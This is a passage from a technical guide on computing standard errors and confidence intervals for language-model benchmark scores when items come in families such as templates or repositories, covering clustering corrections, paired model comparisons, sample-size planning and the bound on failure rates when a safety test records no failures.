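Sometimes an item belongs to two families and neither contains the other. Each item of MGSM, the benchmark of 250 school problems in ten languages, shares a problem with nine items and a language with 249. For a claim about new problems in new languages, the variance is

$$V=V_{\text{problem}}+V_{\text{language}}-V_{\text{item}}$$

where the first two terms are the squared standard errors clustered by problem and by language. The third is the squared naive standard error, which the formula subtracts because both of the other terms include it. MacKinnon and colleagues caution that the theory for this two-way clustering is less settled, and the subtraction can even produce a negative variance in some applications.

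### How few families break the method

Qiu tested the cluster bootstrap on the same designs as the naive interval, with 100 GSM-Symbolic problems or 40 SWE-bench tasks per test.

| Benchmark | Families | Items from each | Coverage of the 95% cluster bootstrap interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 templates | 2 | 97% |
| | 20 templates | 5 | 93% |
| | 10 templates | 10 | 85% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 repositories | 5 | 91% |
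| | 4 repositories | 10 | 82% |
| | 2 repositories | 20 | 53% |
| | 1 repository | 40 | 0% |

With ten templates, the bootstrap is much better than the naive interval, which covered the true score only 51% of the time. With one repository, the bootstrap is far worse than the naive interval, because every resample is that same repository and the bootstrap interval therefore has zero width. The naive interval still covered the true score 83% of the time in that case.

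One cause is that the method measures deviations from the sample mean, which is always closer to the sampled families than the true mean is. With $k$ equal families, the estimated variance is too small by a factor of $(k-1)/k$ on average. It is 10% too small with ten families, 50% too small with two, and zero with one. The estimate is also erratic because it is based on only $k$ totals. If ten templates happen to be about equally hard, the interval will be much too short, and the evaluator cannot tell.

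Qiu's tests made this even harder by fixing the number of problems at each difficulty level, so ten templates meant four at one level and three at each of the other two. If the bootstrap redraws templates within each level, its standard error is about 16% too small on average. It also varies from sample to sample. Taking both problems into account, the t distribution predicts a coverage of about 85%, which is what Qiu measured.

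Rare hard families are also a problem. In the example with templates A to D, nearly a third of all resamples leave out D, the only template on which the model failed every item. A real benchmark with few templates may not contain such a template, in which case none of the resamples will either.

According to MacKinnon and colleagues, no number of clusters guarantees that the method is safe. It can work fairly well with 20 clusters and fail with 200 or more, depending mainly on how much the clusters differ from one another. In simulations they describe with 201 clusters, one of which held half of all observations, tests that should have given false positives 5% of the time did so nearly 50% of the time.

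A short calculation for an average score explains that figure. Suppose half of the items belong to one family, which is easier than average by $a$, and the other half belong to many small families whose deviations cancel out. The benchmark score is then too high by $a/2$. Because the large family raises the mean, its items deviate from that mean by only $a/2$. They make up half of the benchmark, so the clustered standard error is $a/4$. The score is therefore about two standard errors from the true value, no matter how large $a$ is. This puts the true value near the edge of the 95% interval, and small random differences determine whether the interval contains it.

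SWE-bench Verified comes close to this case. A clustered standard error for the whole benchmark would be based on 12 repositories, and one of them, Django, supplies 46% of the tasks.

### Small-sample corrections

The simplest correction multiplies the variance by $k/(k-1)$ and replaces 1.96 with the corresponding value from the t distribution with $k-1$ degrees of freedom. This value is larger because the standard error is itself uncertain.

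| Families | Value used instead of 1.96 | Total increase in the interval's length |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 2.01 | 4% |
| 20 | 2.09 | 10% |
| 10 | 2.26 | 22% |
| 4 | 3.18 | 88% |
| 2 | 12.71 | 817% |

In the four-template example, the standard error rises to 23.6 points and the 95% interval becomes 67% plus or minus 75 points. That interval covers every possible score, which is reasonable with only four templates. The correction is exact if the family averages follow a normal distribution and the families are of equal size. MacKinnon and colleagues find that it often gives intervals that are too narrow when the families differ a lot.

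Robert Bell and Daniel McCaffrey proposed a correction in 2002, now known as CR2, that adjusts each family separately. For a plain average it becomes

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{CR2}}^2=\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_f\frac{T_f^2}{1-m_f/n}$$

where $m_f$ is the number of items in family $f$. Dividing by $1-m_f/n$ partly undoes the family's pull on the mean. If all families are equal, this is the same as multiplying by $k/(k-1)$, so for most template benchmarks CR2 adds nothing to the simple correction. For SWE-bench it multiplies Django's squared total by 1.86. Software usually combines CR2 with a lower number of degrees of freedom when families are unequal.

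The jackknife goes further. It leaves out each family in turn, recalculates the score and measures how far it moves:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{jack}}^2=\frac{k-1}{k}\sum_f\big(\bar s_{(-f)}-\bar s\big)^2$$

Here $\bar s_{(-f)}$ is the average without family $f$. For Django, this amounts to multiplying the squared total by about 3.2. When one family has half of the items, the standard error is $a/2$ instead of $a/4$. MacKinnon and colleagues report that the jackknife tends to be the most reliable of these formulas, though it can be too cautious, and *Leverage, Influence, and the Jackknife in Clustered Regression Models* (2022) comes to a similar conclusion for very uneven clusters. A benchmark maker can also print the scores with each family left out in turn to show whether a single repository or passage drives the result.

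A third option, the wild cluster bootstrap, keeps all the families and randomly flips the signs of their deviations from the accuracy being tested. Suppose we test whether the model in the four-template example could have a true accuracy of 50%. At 50%, it should solve 1.5 items per template, so templates A to D deviate by +1.5, +1.5, +0.5 and −1.5, for a sum of 2. Of the 16 possible patterns of signs, ten produce a sum at least as far from zero as 2. The observed result is therefore unremarkable, and 50% stays in the interval. Repeating the test for every possible accuracy gives the whole interval.

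With four families, the observed pattern and its mirror image make up 2 of the 16 possible sign patterns. The p-value therefore can't fall below 12.5%, and a 95% interval can't exclude any value. Excluding a value at the 5% level requires at least six families. A variant that multiplies the deviations by one of six values, instead of by +1 or −1, relaxes this limit.

MacKinnon and colleagues recommend the wild cluster bootstrap as a routine check, but it also becomes less reliable when clusters are few or uneven. *Fast and Reliable Jackknife and Bootstrap Methods for Cluster-Robust Inference* (2023) introduced improved versions based on the jackknife. *Cluster-Robust Inference in Small Samples Using Bias Corrections* (2026) applied another correction to three well-known economic datasets. With few clusters, the corrected results could differ substantially from those of the standard method,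 but they generally agreed with the wild cluster bootstrap.

Most of this evidence comes from regressions on economic data, but benchmark scores are bounded, which matters for sign-flipping. If a model has an accuracy of 95%, a template can be at most 5 points above the average but as much as 95 points below it. Sign-flipping wrongly treats deviations of the same size as equally likely in both directions. Corrections based on the t distribution are also less reliable on such lopsided data. Qiu cites a position paper by Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), who found that intervals based on the normal distribution are unreliable for evaluations with a few hundred items or fewer. Even a benchmark with thousands of items can have an effective sample size that small when the items come in families.

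### Borrowing ρ from other data

When a benchmark has too few families to estimate how much they differ, earlier results may provide an estimate. Qiu estimated ρ on separate data and multiplied the naive interval's length by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. On GSM-Symbolic, the separate data came from 15 other original questions and gave a ρ of 0.74. For ten templates with ten variants each, the naive standard error was about 3.4 points and the multiplier was 2.77. The corrected standard error was therefore 9.4 points, compared with an actual standard deviation of 9.2 for the score.

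The widened intervals had 93% to 98% coverage on tests with shared templates. For SWE-bench, Qiu took ρ from the public results of ten other systems, and coverage was 94% to 95% even when all 40 tasks came from one repository. A method that used only those 40 tasks could not have achieved this coverage.

The approach failed for the more lenient score, which requires only one success in 16 attempts. Coverage was 85% with 20 templates and 76% with ten. Estimating its noisy ρ from 24 questions instead of 15 raised coverage only to 88% and 82%. Qiu therefore advises evaluators to label such intervals as uncalibrated.

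Borrowing ρ from another dataset avoids the problem of having few families, but it assumes that ρ is about the same in both datasets. Qiu's mathematics results support this assumption for the same model on new questions, and the SWE-bench results support it for a typical new system on the same tasks. Neither set of results supports using an old model's ρ for a much stronger model, which may make only scattered errors or may fail a few families completely.

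### Hierarchical models

A hierarchical model describes the families explicitly instead of only correcting for them. For right-or-wrong items, a simple version is

$$\ln\frac{p_{fi}}{1-p_{fi}}=\alpha+a_f+b_{fi},\qquad a_f\sim N(0,\tau^2),\quad b_{fi}\sim N(0,\omega^2)$$

where $p_{fi}$ is the model's chance of solving item $i$ of family $f$. The family effect $a_f$ shifts all items of a family up or down, and the item effect $b_{fi}$ shifts a single item. The software estimates $\alpha$ and the two standard deviations $\tau$ and $\omega$ together. To separate item effects from luck, it needs several attempts at each item or results from several language models.

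The estimate for each family also draws on results from the other families, which statisticians call partial pooling. If a model fails all three variants of template D, its estimated success rate on that template is above zero but below the overall average. The fewer items a family has, the closer its estimate is to the average.

However, the method relies on more assumptions than the clustered standard error. It assumes that family effects follow a normal distribution on the log-odds scale, which is violated by a benchmark with many easy templates and a handful of impossible ones. It also assumes that items in a family are equally related to one another, unless the evaluator adds further terms.

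When working on the log-odds scale, the evaluator has to average success rates over the distribution of families to get generalized accuracy. With $\alpha=2$, $\tau=2$ and no item effects, a typical template has a success rate of 88%, but generalized accuracy, the average over all templates, is only about 77%. The average is lower because hard templates fall further below 88% than easy ones can rise above it.

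The mixed models that NIST tested belong to this class. Their accuracy estimates were close to simple averages on both real and simulated data. They also showed that GPQA-Diamond's chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 language models, and that the question writers' difficulty labels had little relation to how hard the questions were for those models.

On a benchmark built from templates, a mixed model needs a difficulty effect for each family of questions as well as for each question. Without family effects, it treats each item's difficulty as an independent draw, so its interval would be too narrow. If the data cover several language models, the mixed model also needs separate family effects for each one, because one language model may do poorly on a template where the others do well.

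*HiBayES* (2025), by Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute, presents a framework for hierarchical models. It uses Bayesian estimation, which combines the data with a prior, a distribution over the values considered plausible beforehand. The first example is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's results on 1,257 coding items and 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all items mostly reflects the reasoning items, whereas the hierarchical estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domains.

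Luettgau and colleagues also report that the conventional error bars were much narrower than the Bayesian intervals, and conclude that the conventional bars can lead to overconfidence. But those bars extended one standard error on each side, while the Bayesian intervals covered 95% of the probability. That difference alone would make the Bayesian intervals about twice as long.

Although the example's model is hierarchical, it also doesn't allow for item families. It has one success rate for each domain, so it treats all 6,768 reasoning answers as independent once that rate is known. Yet many of them come from RACE-H, in which several questions share a passage. The framework can include a level for families, but the evaluator has to add it.

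With few families, the prior largely determines the interval. In the same example, the prior for the standard deviation between domains puts 95% of its weight below about 0.2 on the log-odds scale, which is about 3 percentage points at 80% accuracy. The templates in the running example, with ρ = 0.3, have a standard deviation of 22 points. An evaluator who copied this prior for a set of ten templates would be assuming that templates hardly differ, and would get a short interval whatever the data showed. Luettgau and colleagues recommend checking what a prior implies before fitting the model, and they argue that a stated prior is at least open to criticism. When there are few families, reporting the interval under two or three different priors is sensible.

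Fitting such a model takes more care than applying a formula. The software explores possible parameter values by random simulation, typically in four separate runs, and the evaluator has to check that the runs agree. A clustered standard error requires no such check, but the evaluator also gets no warning when it is badly wrong.

### What evaluation software computes

Most evaluation tools don't allow for families by default, and some report no uncertainty at all. In *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, Arawjo (2026) found that two widely used industry tools, Weave from Weights & Biases and promptfoo, offered no measure of uncertainty. Arawjo's own earlier tool, ChainForge, draws bar charts without error bars. In November 2024, Miller found that the built-in standard error in Inspect, from the UK AI Security Institute, was the naive one, and that OpenAI's evals framework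 used a bootstrap. Defaults can change between versions, so an evaluator should check whether the tool accepts a family label for each item and uses it in the calculation.

Arawjo's new Python package, evalstats, automatically chooses a suitable interval for small evaluations. It recognises repeated runs of the same item and avoids bootstrap intervals because they performed poorly in simulations with fewer than 100 items. It reports no statistics for fewer than 15 items. Luettgau and colleagues provide a test version of a HiBayES package. Evaluators can use general statistical software for the corrections from econometrics, such as clubSandwich in R for CR2, summclust in Stata for the jackknife, and boottest in Stata or Julia for the wild cluster bootstrap.

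An evaluator whose tool offers only the naive standard error can get a clustered one by averaging the scores within each family and entering the averages as if they were items. For templates A to D, the entries would be 1, 1, 0.67 and 0. The general formula for the standard error of a mean then gives 23.6 points, the same as the clustered standard error with the $k/(k-1)$ correction. (The formula for right-or-wrong scores doesn't work because 0.67 is neither 0 nor 1.) If the families differ in size, the result is the standard error of an average that gives every family the same weight. SWE-bench Verified would have 12 rows if entered this way, and evalstats would not report an interval.

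## Comparing models and choosing how many sources to sample

Most people read benchmark scores to find out which of two models is better. The error bars on the two scores are a poor guide to this comparison, because both models usually answer the same items and tend to get many of the same ones wrong. Evaluators can compare the models more precisely by using the difference between their scores on each item. These differences are still correlated within families of related items, but not to the same degree as the scores themselves.

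### Subtracting first, then clustering

Miller recommends subtracting one model's score from the other's on every item and analysing the differences $d_{fi}$ as if they were scores. The clustered standard error has the same form as before:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_f D_f^2},\qquad D_f=\sum_i (d_{fi}-\bar d)$$

In the previous section's example, one model solved 8 of the 12 items from four templates. A new, second model solves 6 of them.

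| Template | First model | Second model | Sum of differences | $D_f$ | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| B | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 1, 0 | 2 | +1.5 | 2.25 |
| C | 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |
| D | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | −0.5 | 0.25 |

The first model leads by 16.7 points, with a standard error of $\sqrt3/12$, or 14.4 points. Combining the clustered standard errors of the two separate scores (20.4 and 18.6 points) would instead give a standard error of 27.6 points. Most of the reduction comes from template D, which accounted for two thirds of the variance of the first model's score but has little effect on the comparison because both models fail it completely.

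Readers who have only the published standard errors can get the same result if they also know the correlation $r$ between the two models' results:

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\sqrt{\mathrm{SE}_A^2+\mathrm{SE}_B^2-2r\,\mathrm{SE}_A\,\mathrm{SE}_B}$$

Miller therefore asks developers to publish $r$ along with the scores. If the standard errors are clustered, $r$ has to be the correlation between the models' family totals, which can be quite different from the correlation between their scores on single items.

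### The correlation of the differences

Pairing removes whatever makes an item equally hard for both models. To see what remains, take the split of a model's score that explained Yen's Q3 and divide its last part in two:

$$s_{mfi}=\mu_m+b_f+c_{mf}+g_{fi}+h_{mfi}$$

As before, $b_f$ is the family's easiness for all models and $c_{mf}$ is this model's own strength or weakness on it. The new terms are $g_{fi}$, which is how easy the item is for every model compared with the rest of its family, and $h_{mfi}$, which is everything else, including luck. When we subtract model B's score from model A's, $b_f$ and $g_{fi}$ cancel, but $c_{Af}-c_{Bf}$ does not. If the two models' deviations are independent and equally variable, the intraclass correlation of the differences is

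$$\rho_d=\frac{\sigma_c^2}{\sigma_c^2+\sigma_h^2}$$

For a comparison, this value replaces ρ in the design effect. It can be smaller or larger than the ρ of the scores. Suppose two models each score 80% on 1,000 items from 100 templates, with ρ = 0.3 for each model's scores. The three cases below differ only in how much of the difficulty the models share.

| Difficulty shared by both models | Items on which they disagree | ρ of the differences | Naive paired standard error (points) | Clustered paired standard error (points) |
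|---|---|---|---|---|
| All differences between templates | 22% | 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Most differences between templates | 26% | 0.14 | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Most differences between templates and between variants | 10% | 0.36 | 1.0 | 2.1 |

Without pairing, the clustered standard error of the difference would be 3.4 points in every row. Pairing always reduces it here, but the naive paired standard error is correct only in the top row. In the bottom row, the models agree on nearly everything except a few templates that suit one of them. The naive paired standard error there is less than half the correct one, although ρ for either model alone is only 0.3.

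Q3 has the same formula, so it can serve as a rough guide to $\rho_d$ for a typical pair of models.

### Two leaders and 116 rules

*DiagnosticIQ*, the maintenance benchmark with 5,180 questions from 118 rules, ran the paired test twice on its top two models. The test divides the average difference between the models by its standard error to get $t$, and the p-value is the chance that two equally good models would differ at least that much. Treating every question as independent gave $t$ = 1.43 and p = 0.15. Using one average difference per rule, over 116 rules, gave $t$ = 0.66 and p = 0.51.

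Neither result is significant, so clustering did not overturn a conclusion, but it raised the estimated probability of a gap this large arising by chance from about one in seven to about one in two. According to the paper, no pair among the four closest frontier models could be separated at the rule level.

An analysis in the paper's appendix had seemed more decisive. It converted the results to Elo ratings, which rank models by how often each beats the others, and found a "statistically distinguishable" lead for Claude Opus 4.6. The bootstrap behind that finding resampled single questions, and the main text rejects it for that reason. (The published intervals for Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro also overlap slightly.)

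The published figures allow a rough estimate of $\rho_d$. If the two models in the test are Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which rank first and second on the plain average, the gap is 0.81 points when questions count equally and 0.86 points when rules count equally. Dividing each gap by its $t$ gives standard errors of about 0.57 and 1.30 points. The design effect is then about 5, and $\rho_d$ is about 0.1. That is lower than the 0.16 to 0.22 estimated earlier for single scores, as expected if some rules are hard for both models. Pairing greatly reduces the rule-level standard error of the difference, from the 2.9 points implied by the two models' separate intervals to about 1.30.

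### Ranks on a leaderboard

A leaderboard with 15 models compares 105 pairs at once. One way to express the uncertainty is to give an interval for each model's rank. A model's best possible rank is one more than the number of models that are significantly better, and its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number that are significantly worse.

In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) calculated such intervals for 15 models on MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects. They used 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt, for a total of 570,000 answers per model. The ranks were clear when every answer counted as a separate unit, but when the 57 subjects were the units, the intervals overlapped and three models could each have been fourth. The average differences between models were the same in both analyses, and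 only their standard errors changed.

The ranks look clear-cut only because the analysis treats all 570,000 answers as independent. If they were, the standard error of the difference between two models that disagree on a quarter of their answers would be at most about 0.07 points, so almost any gap would be significant. Neuhof and Benjamini say that this analysis supports claims only about the exact evaluation set. The wide intervals allow for new subjects, which some readers may not need, since a new edition of MMLU would probably keep the same 57. For new questions in those subjects, the natural unit of analysis is the question, averaged over its wordings, with the subject mix held fixed.

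Prompt wording mattered less than subject. With prompts as the units, the models' ranks were again clear-cut, even with only 57 of the 100 prompts. There were also large differences between subjects that the averages didn't show. On virology, for example, nearly all models were statistically tied.

Testing many pairs of models creates a separate problem, because some will look different by luck. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, simulated four equally good models and ran all six pairwise tests at the 5% level. At least one test gave a false positive in 19% of the simulations. Among six small models tested on 1,497 real questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, five of the 15 pairs differed significantly, and three still did after a correction for the number of tests.

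Correcting for the number of tests doesn't fix a standard error that ignores families. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, which gives a threshold of 0.33% for each of 15 pairs of models. But if the differences have a design effect of 3.7, a test that ignores families still gives a false positive at that threshold for about 13% of pairs of equally good models.

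Mandujano Reyes proposes a mixed model that includes an effect for each cluster of questions. Each effect is the same for every language model, so it cancels when language models are compared, just as $b_f$ does above. The evaluator still has to add separate family effects for each language model, as described in the previous section.

Several recent analyses find that many differences between models in published rankings are not statistically significant, even if the items are independent. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which describes a Python library for such tests, reanalysed the MMLU scores of nine older models. Three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant after correction. Only the overall scores were public, so the reanalysis could not use a paired test, which would be more sensitive. Chandrahas therefore calls three an upper bound. This bound holds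 only if the questions are unrelated, because related questions would increase the number of non-significant gaps.

*Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) sets a stricter standard. It divides the number of items in a benchmark by the number needed to detect the gap between two models 80% of the time. This ratio was below 1 for 11 of 40 pairs on an older public leaderboard and for four of the nine neighbouring pairs in the MMLU-Pro top ten. To allow for families, one would divide the ratio by the design effect of the differences. A ratio of 2 would fall to 0.9 at a design effect of 2.25.

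### Choosing a training checkpoint

During training, developers save many versions of a model, called checkpoints, and often keep the one that scores highest on a small test. Neighbouring checkpoints are nearly the same model, so the true differences between them are small and chance strongly affects which one scores highest.

*What Broke & Why* (2026), an account of practical problems in reinforcement learning, describes developers who chose checkpoints using 36 questions. With that many questions, the 95% margin for a score near 50% is about 16 points either way. When the developers measured the best checkpoints again on 500 samples, the scores were 7 to 11 points lower, and the gaps they had used to choose between checkpoints were smaller than the noise. The one conclusion that held up was that a particular version of the training method was the best of its family.

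The peaks fell because the highest of several noisy scores is usually high partly by chance. *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that, for this reason, measuring the improvement on the same items used to choose the checkpoint can overstate it. In its mathematics experiments, more validation data led to better choices of checkpoint, but the data could not establish that the chosen checkpoint was better than the last one.

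Moving from 36 questions to 500 helps much less if the 500 come from few sources. With 20 templates and $\rho_d$ = 0.3, 500 questions would give about as much information as 61 independent ones. Qiu points out that automated research systems, which test many candidates on small subsets, face this problem on every run. The problem is worst when each candidate gets its own subset. If all candidates answer the same items, pairing removes the effect of shared difficulty from the comparison, but an unbiased score for the winner still requires a new set of items.

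Averaging several attempts can make a paired comparison much more sensitive. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, used SWE-bench Verified to compare two training runs that started from the same checkpoint. An unpaired analysis showed no meaningful difference. In a paired analysis, the difference was 1.7 standard errors, and averaging each run over five consecutive checkpoints raised it to 3.5. For runs this closely related, the standard error from random variation between attempts was about six times the standard error from the choice of tasks.

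Wang's analysis treats tasks as independent, and that assumption matters more when scores are averaged over several attempts. Averaging reduces luck but does not change each model's strengths in particular families, so $\rho_d$ rises. If luck accounts for half of the variance of a single score in the middle row of the table above, going from one attempt per item to 16 raises $\rho_d$ from 0.14 to 0.33. The naive standard error falls from 1.6 points to 1.0, but the clustered one falls only from 2.4 to 2.1.

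A steady gap between two training curves does not prove that one run is better, because every point on both curves comes from the same questions. Wang imagines two runs whose training data each contain about half of the test questions, chosen at random. Neither run can solve a question it has not seen, but one happens to have seen slightly more of them, so it stays ahead across checkpoints. Such accidental leads would be larger if all the questions from a template or repository leaked together.

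### How many items a comparison needs

The chance that a test detects a real difference of a given size is called its power, and 80% is the usual target. For two models that answer the same independent items, Miller gives the number of items as

$$n=\frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\,\big(\omega^2+\sigma_A^2/K_A+\sigma_B^2/K_B\big)}{\delta^2}$$

Here $\delta$ is the difference to detect, and $\omega^2$ is the variance across items of the difference between the models' long-run success rates. The other two terms account for chance variation between attempts, where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are each model's average variance between attempts at the same item, and $K_A$ and $K_B$ are the numbers of attempts per item. For a 5% significance level and 80% power, the $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84, and the square of their sum is 7.85.

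In his example, Miller sets $\omega^2$ to 1/9, leaves out luck, and aims to detect a difference of 3 points. This requires 969 items, so he concludes that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000. The value of 1/9 is a small slip. Miller derives it from success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1 and a correlation of 0.5 between the models, but those assumptions give 1/12, which would require only 727 items. A value of 1/9 corresponds to a correlation of one third.

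Leaving out luck has a larger effect. In Miller's other example, with evenly spread success rates, each model's luck has a variance of 1/6. Including it raises the required number of items from 969 to almost 3,900 with one attempt per item, or to about 1,700 with four. Wang offers a rule of thumb based on many real pairs of models. For right-or-wrong scores with one attempt per item, the variance of the difference is usually close to $p(1-p)$, the variance of a single model's score at accuracy $p$. For two models near 80%, detecting a 3-point difference then takes about 1,400 items. The rule works best for models of similar strength and fails when accuracy is near the level of random guessing.

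An evaluator with a fixed benchmark can use the formula to calculate the smallest difference the test can reliably detect, which is 2.8 standard errors. Didenko and colleagues acknowledge that their 225 value scenarios fall well short of the 1,000 items needed to detect a 3-point effect. Under the assumptions of Miller's example, 225 items can detect a difference of about 6 points. For the leaders on *DiagnosticIQ*, the standard error is 1.30 points, so the smallest detectable difference is 3.6 points. Detecting their 0.86-point gap would take about 18 times as many rules, or roughly 2,100.

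When items come in families, the required number of items is multiplied by $1+(m-1)\rho_d$. The following table shows the results for Miller's 969 items with $\rho_d$ = 0.3.

| Variants per template | Templates needed | Total items |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 969 | 969 |
| 2 | 630 | 1,260 |
| 5 | 427 | 2,135 |
| 10 | 359 | 3,590 |
| 50 | 305 | 15,250 |

Reaching the target requires at least $969\times0.3$, or 291, templates, so a benchmark with 100 templates can't reach it by adding more variants.

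Miller adjusts for clusters by putting clustered variances from earlier data into the sample-size formula. This works if the new benchmark's families are the same size as the old one's. To compare designs with different family sizes, the evaluator needs a separate estimate of $\rho_d$, which they can get by applying the usual analysis of variance to the score differences between two earlier models.

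Cost also matters, since a new template takes more work than a new variant. If a template costs $c_f$ to write and check, and each variant costs $c_v$ to produce and run, the most precise design for a given budget has about

$$m=\sqrt{\frac{c_f}{c_v}\cdot\frac{1-\rho_d}{\rho_d}}$$

variants per template. Survey planners use the same formula to decide how many households to interview in each village. If a template costs as much as 20 variants, the best number is about seven at $\rho_d$ = 0.3 and three at $\rho_d$ = 0.74. Producing 50 variants of each would make sense only if new templates were extremely expensive or $\rho_d$ were very low.

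### Predicting the spread in advance

These calculations require a value for ρ before anyone has run the evaluation. Qiu tested whether earlier results give an accurate enough estimate, and recommends the following procedure.

1. Label each item with the source that would change in a new draw, such as its template or repository, and fix the mix of subjects and difficulty levels.
2. Estimate ρ and the variances from results outside the evaluation. These can be earlier systems' results on the same benchmark, or a pilot with several problems from each of at least 15 sources that the evaluation will not use.
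3. Predict the standard deviation of the score for every allocation that fits the budget, allowing for the limited number of sources available.
4. Choose an allocation that meets the target.
5. After the evaluation, multiply the length of the naive interval by $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\hat\rho}$.

The allowance in step 3 consists of finite-population terms. One is the factor $1-k/K$ from the previous section, and a second factor does the same for variants. For $k$ of $K$ templates and $m$ of the $M$ variants of each, with all templates at one difficulty level, the variance is

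$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar s)=\Big(1-\frac kK\Big)\frac{\sigma_T^2}{k}+\Big(1-\frac mM\Big)\frac{\sigma_V^2}{km}+\frac{\sigma_L^2}{km}$$

where the three variances describe differences between templates, differences between variants, and luck in an item's score. Luck has no such factor because every attempt is new. With several difficulty levels, Qiu applies the formula to each level and combines the results.

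Qiu then compared the predictions with measured spreads. The table gives each design's standard deviation relative to a baseline. The baseline was one problem from each of 100 templates for GSM-Symbolic and 40 randomly drawn tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

| Benchmark | Sources × items from each | Kish's formula | With finite-population terms | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM-Symbolic | 50 × 2 | 1.32 | 1.50 | 1.51 |
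| | 20 × 5 | 1.99 | 2.45 | 2.45 |
| | 10 × 10 | 2.77 | 3.49 | 3.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified | 8 × 5 | 1.07 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| | 4 × 10 | 1.16 | 1.13 | 1.10 |
| | 2 × 20 | 1.31 | 1.27 | 1.25 |
| | 1 × 40 | 1.57 | 1.24 | 1.16 |

The predictions are within 3% of the measurements on SWE-bench with two or more repositories, and closer still on GSM-Symbolic. Kish's formula is too low on GSM-Symbolic because the 100 baseline templates included 40 of the 85 available at the standard level and 30 of the 40 at the hardest. Scores vary unusually little when a test uses so many of the available templates, so designs with few templates look worse by comparison than the formula predicts.

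The figures are medians, and single predictions were less accurate. With a pilot of 15 questions on GSM-Symbolic, most had errors between −13% and +16%. For the ten-template design, a pilot of only six questions could underestimate the ratio by 38%. On SWE-bench, predictions based on three earlier systems were nearly as accurate as those based on ten, but they describe a typical system. With 20 tasks from each of two repositories, the middle half of the systems had ratios from 1.13 to 1.37.

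### Meeting a 4-point target

In Qiu's worked example, a team has a budget of 100 GSM-Symbolic problems and wants a score with a standard deviation of at most 4 points. The formula predicts 2.6 points for 100 templates with one variant each, 3.9 for 50 with two, 6.4 for 20 with five, and 9.1 for 10 with 10. Fifty templates are therefore enough, and the measured standard deviation for that design was also 3.9 points. A team with only 20 templates would need to add templates rather than variants.

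This example estimates the score on the whole pool of templates. For a claim about school mathematics in general, the pool is itself a sample, so the factor $1-k/K$ no longer applies. With two variants per template, the naive standard error of about 3.4 points is then multiplied by $\sqrt{1.74}$, which gives 4.5 points and misses the 4-point target. At ρ = 0.74, 100 problems would have to come from about 66 templates to meet that target. Finite-population terms are essential for checking predictions against a fixed pool, but a team that used them for a general claim would plan too small a benchmark.

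The same distinction determines how much to widen the interval in step 5. For ten templates with ten variants each, Qiu multiplies the naive standard error by 2.8, the factor from Kish's formula, rather than by the 3.5 ratio. The small pool had reduced the spread of the baseline used for that ratio, but it does not reduce the naive standard error.

A pilot isn't always worth running. The one for GSM-Symbolic took 2,560 model calls, compared with 1,600 for the evaluation itself. A pilot is worthwhile if the team will reuse its estimate of ρ for many evaluations of the same model, or of checkpoints similar enough to have the same ρ. For SWE-bench, earlier results are public, so planning requires no new model calls. Those results show, for example, that 40 tasks from two repositories provide about as much information as 26 tasks drawn at random.

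The method did not work for pass@16, which requires only one success in 16 attempts. Its widened intervals had poor coverage, as the previous section described, and its predicted spread was too low. For ten templates with ten variants each, Kish's formula predicted a ratio of 1.89, but the measured ratio was 2.39. Qiu sees two possible causes and could not separate them. The pilot may have been too small to estimate ρ for such a score. The formula also lacked finite-population terms, because 16 attempts yield only one right-or-wrong result per problem, and a single result can't be used to separate luck from real differences between variants.

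Qiu's tests also concern the spread of one model's score, and nobody has yet shown that $\rho_d$ is as predictable. It depends on two models, and replacing one with a newer model may change which templates the pair differs on. SWE-bench would be a good place to check, since 129 systems have results on the same 500 tasks, which gives more than 8,000 pairs. Until someone does, a team planning a comparison can estimate $\rho_d$ from several earlier pairs of models and use one of the higher values.

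## Safety tests that find few or no failures

Suppose a model refuses all 520 harmful requests in a safety test. Its failure rate on the test is 0%, and every standard error described so far is also zero. The naive formula multiplies by the failure rate, which is zero. In the clustered formula, no family deviates from the mean, so every total $T_f$ is zero. A bootstrap redraws only refusals, so its estimate never varies. The usual estimate of ρ is undefined because it becomes zero divided by zero. Taken literally, the zero standard errors would mean that the model is certain never to fail.

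Scores at or near this limit are common in safety testing. In the GPT-5 system card, which describes the model's pre-release tests, OpenAI writes that recent models perform "close to perfectly" on its standard set of disallowed requests, and that the test is no longer useful for detecting small changes. xAI's model card for Grok 4.20 (2026) lists a violation rate of 0.00 for harmful chat requests. The table rounds to two decimals and gives no counts, so 0.00 could mean no failures or, for example, four in 1,000 prompts.

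### The upper bound for independent prompts

A clean result still rules out high failure rates. A model that fails a share $p$ of independent prompts passes all $n$ of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability has fallen to 5%:

$$p_{\text{upper}}=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

The approximation works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Doctors call it the rule of three, from a 1983 article by James Hanley and Abby Lippman-Hand on treatments with no observed side effects. For 0 failures in 520 prompts, the exact bound is 0.57% (one failure in 174 prompts), and the rule of three gives 0.58%.

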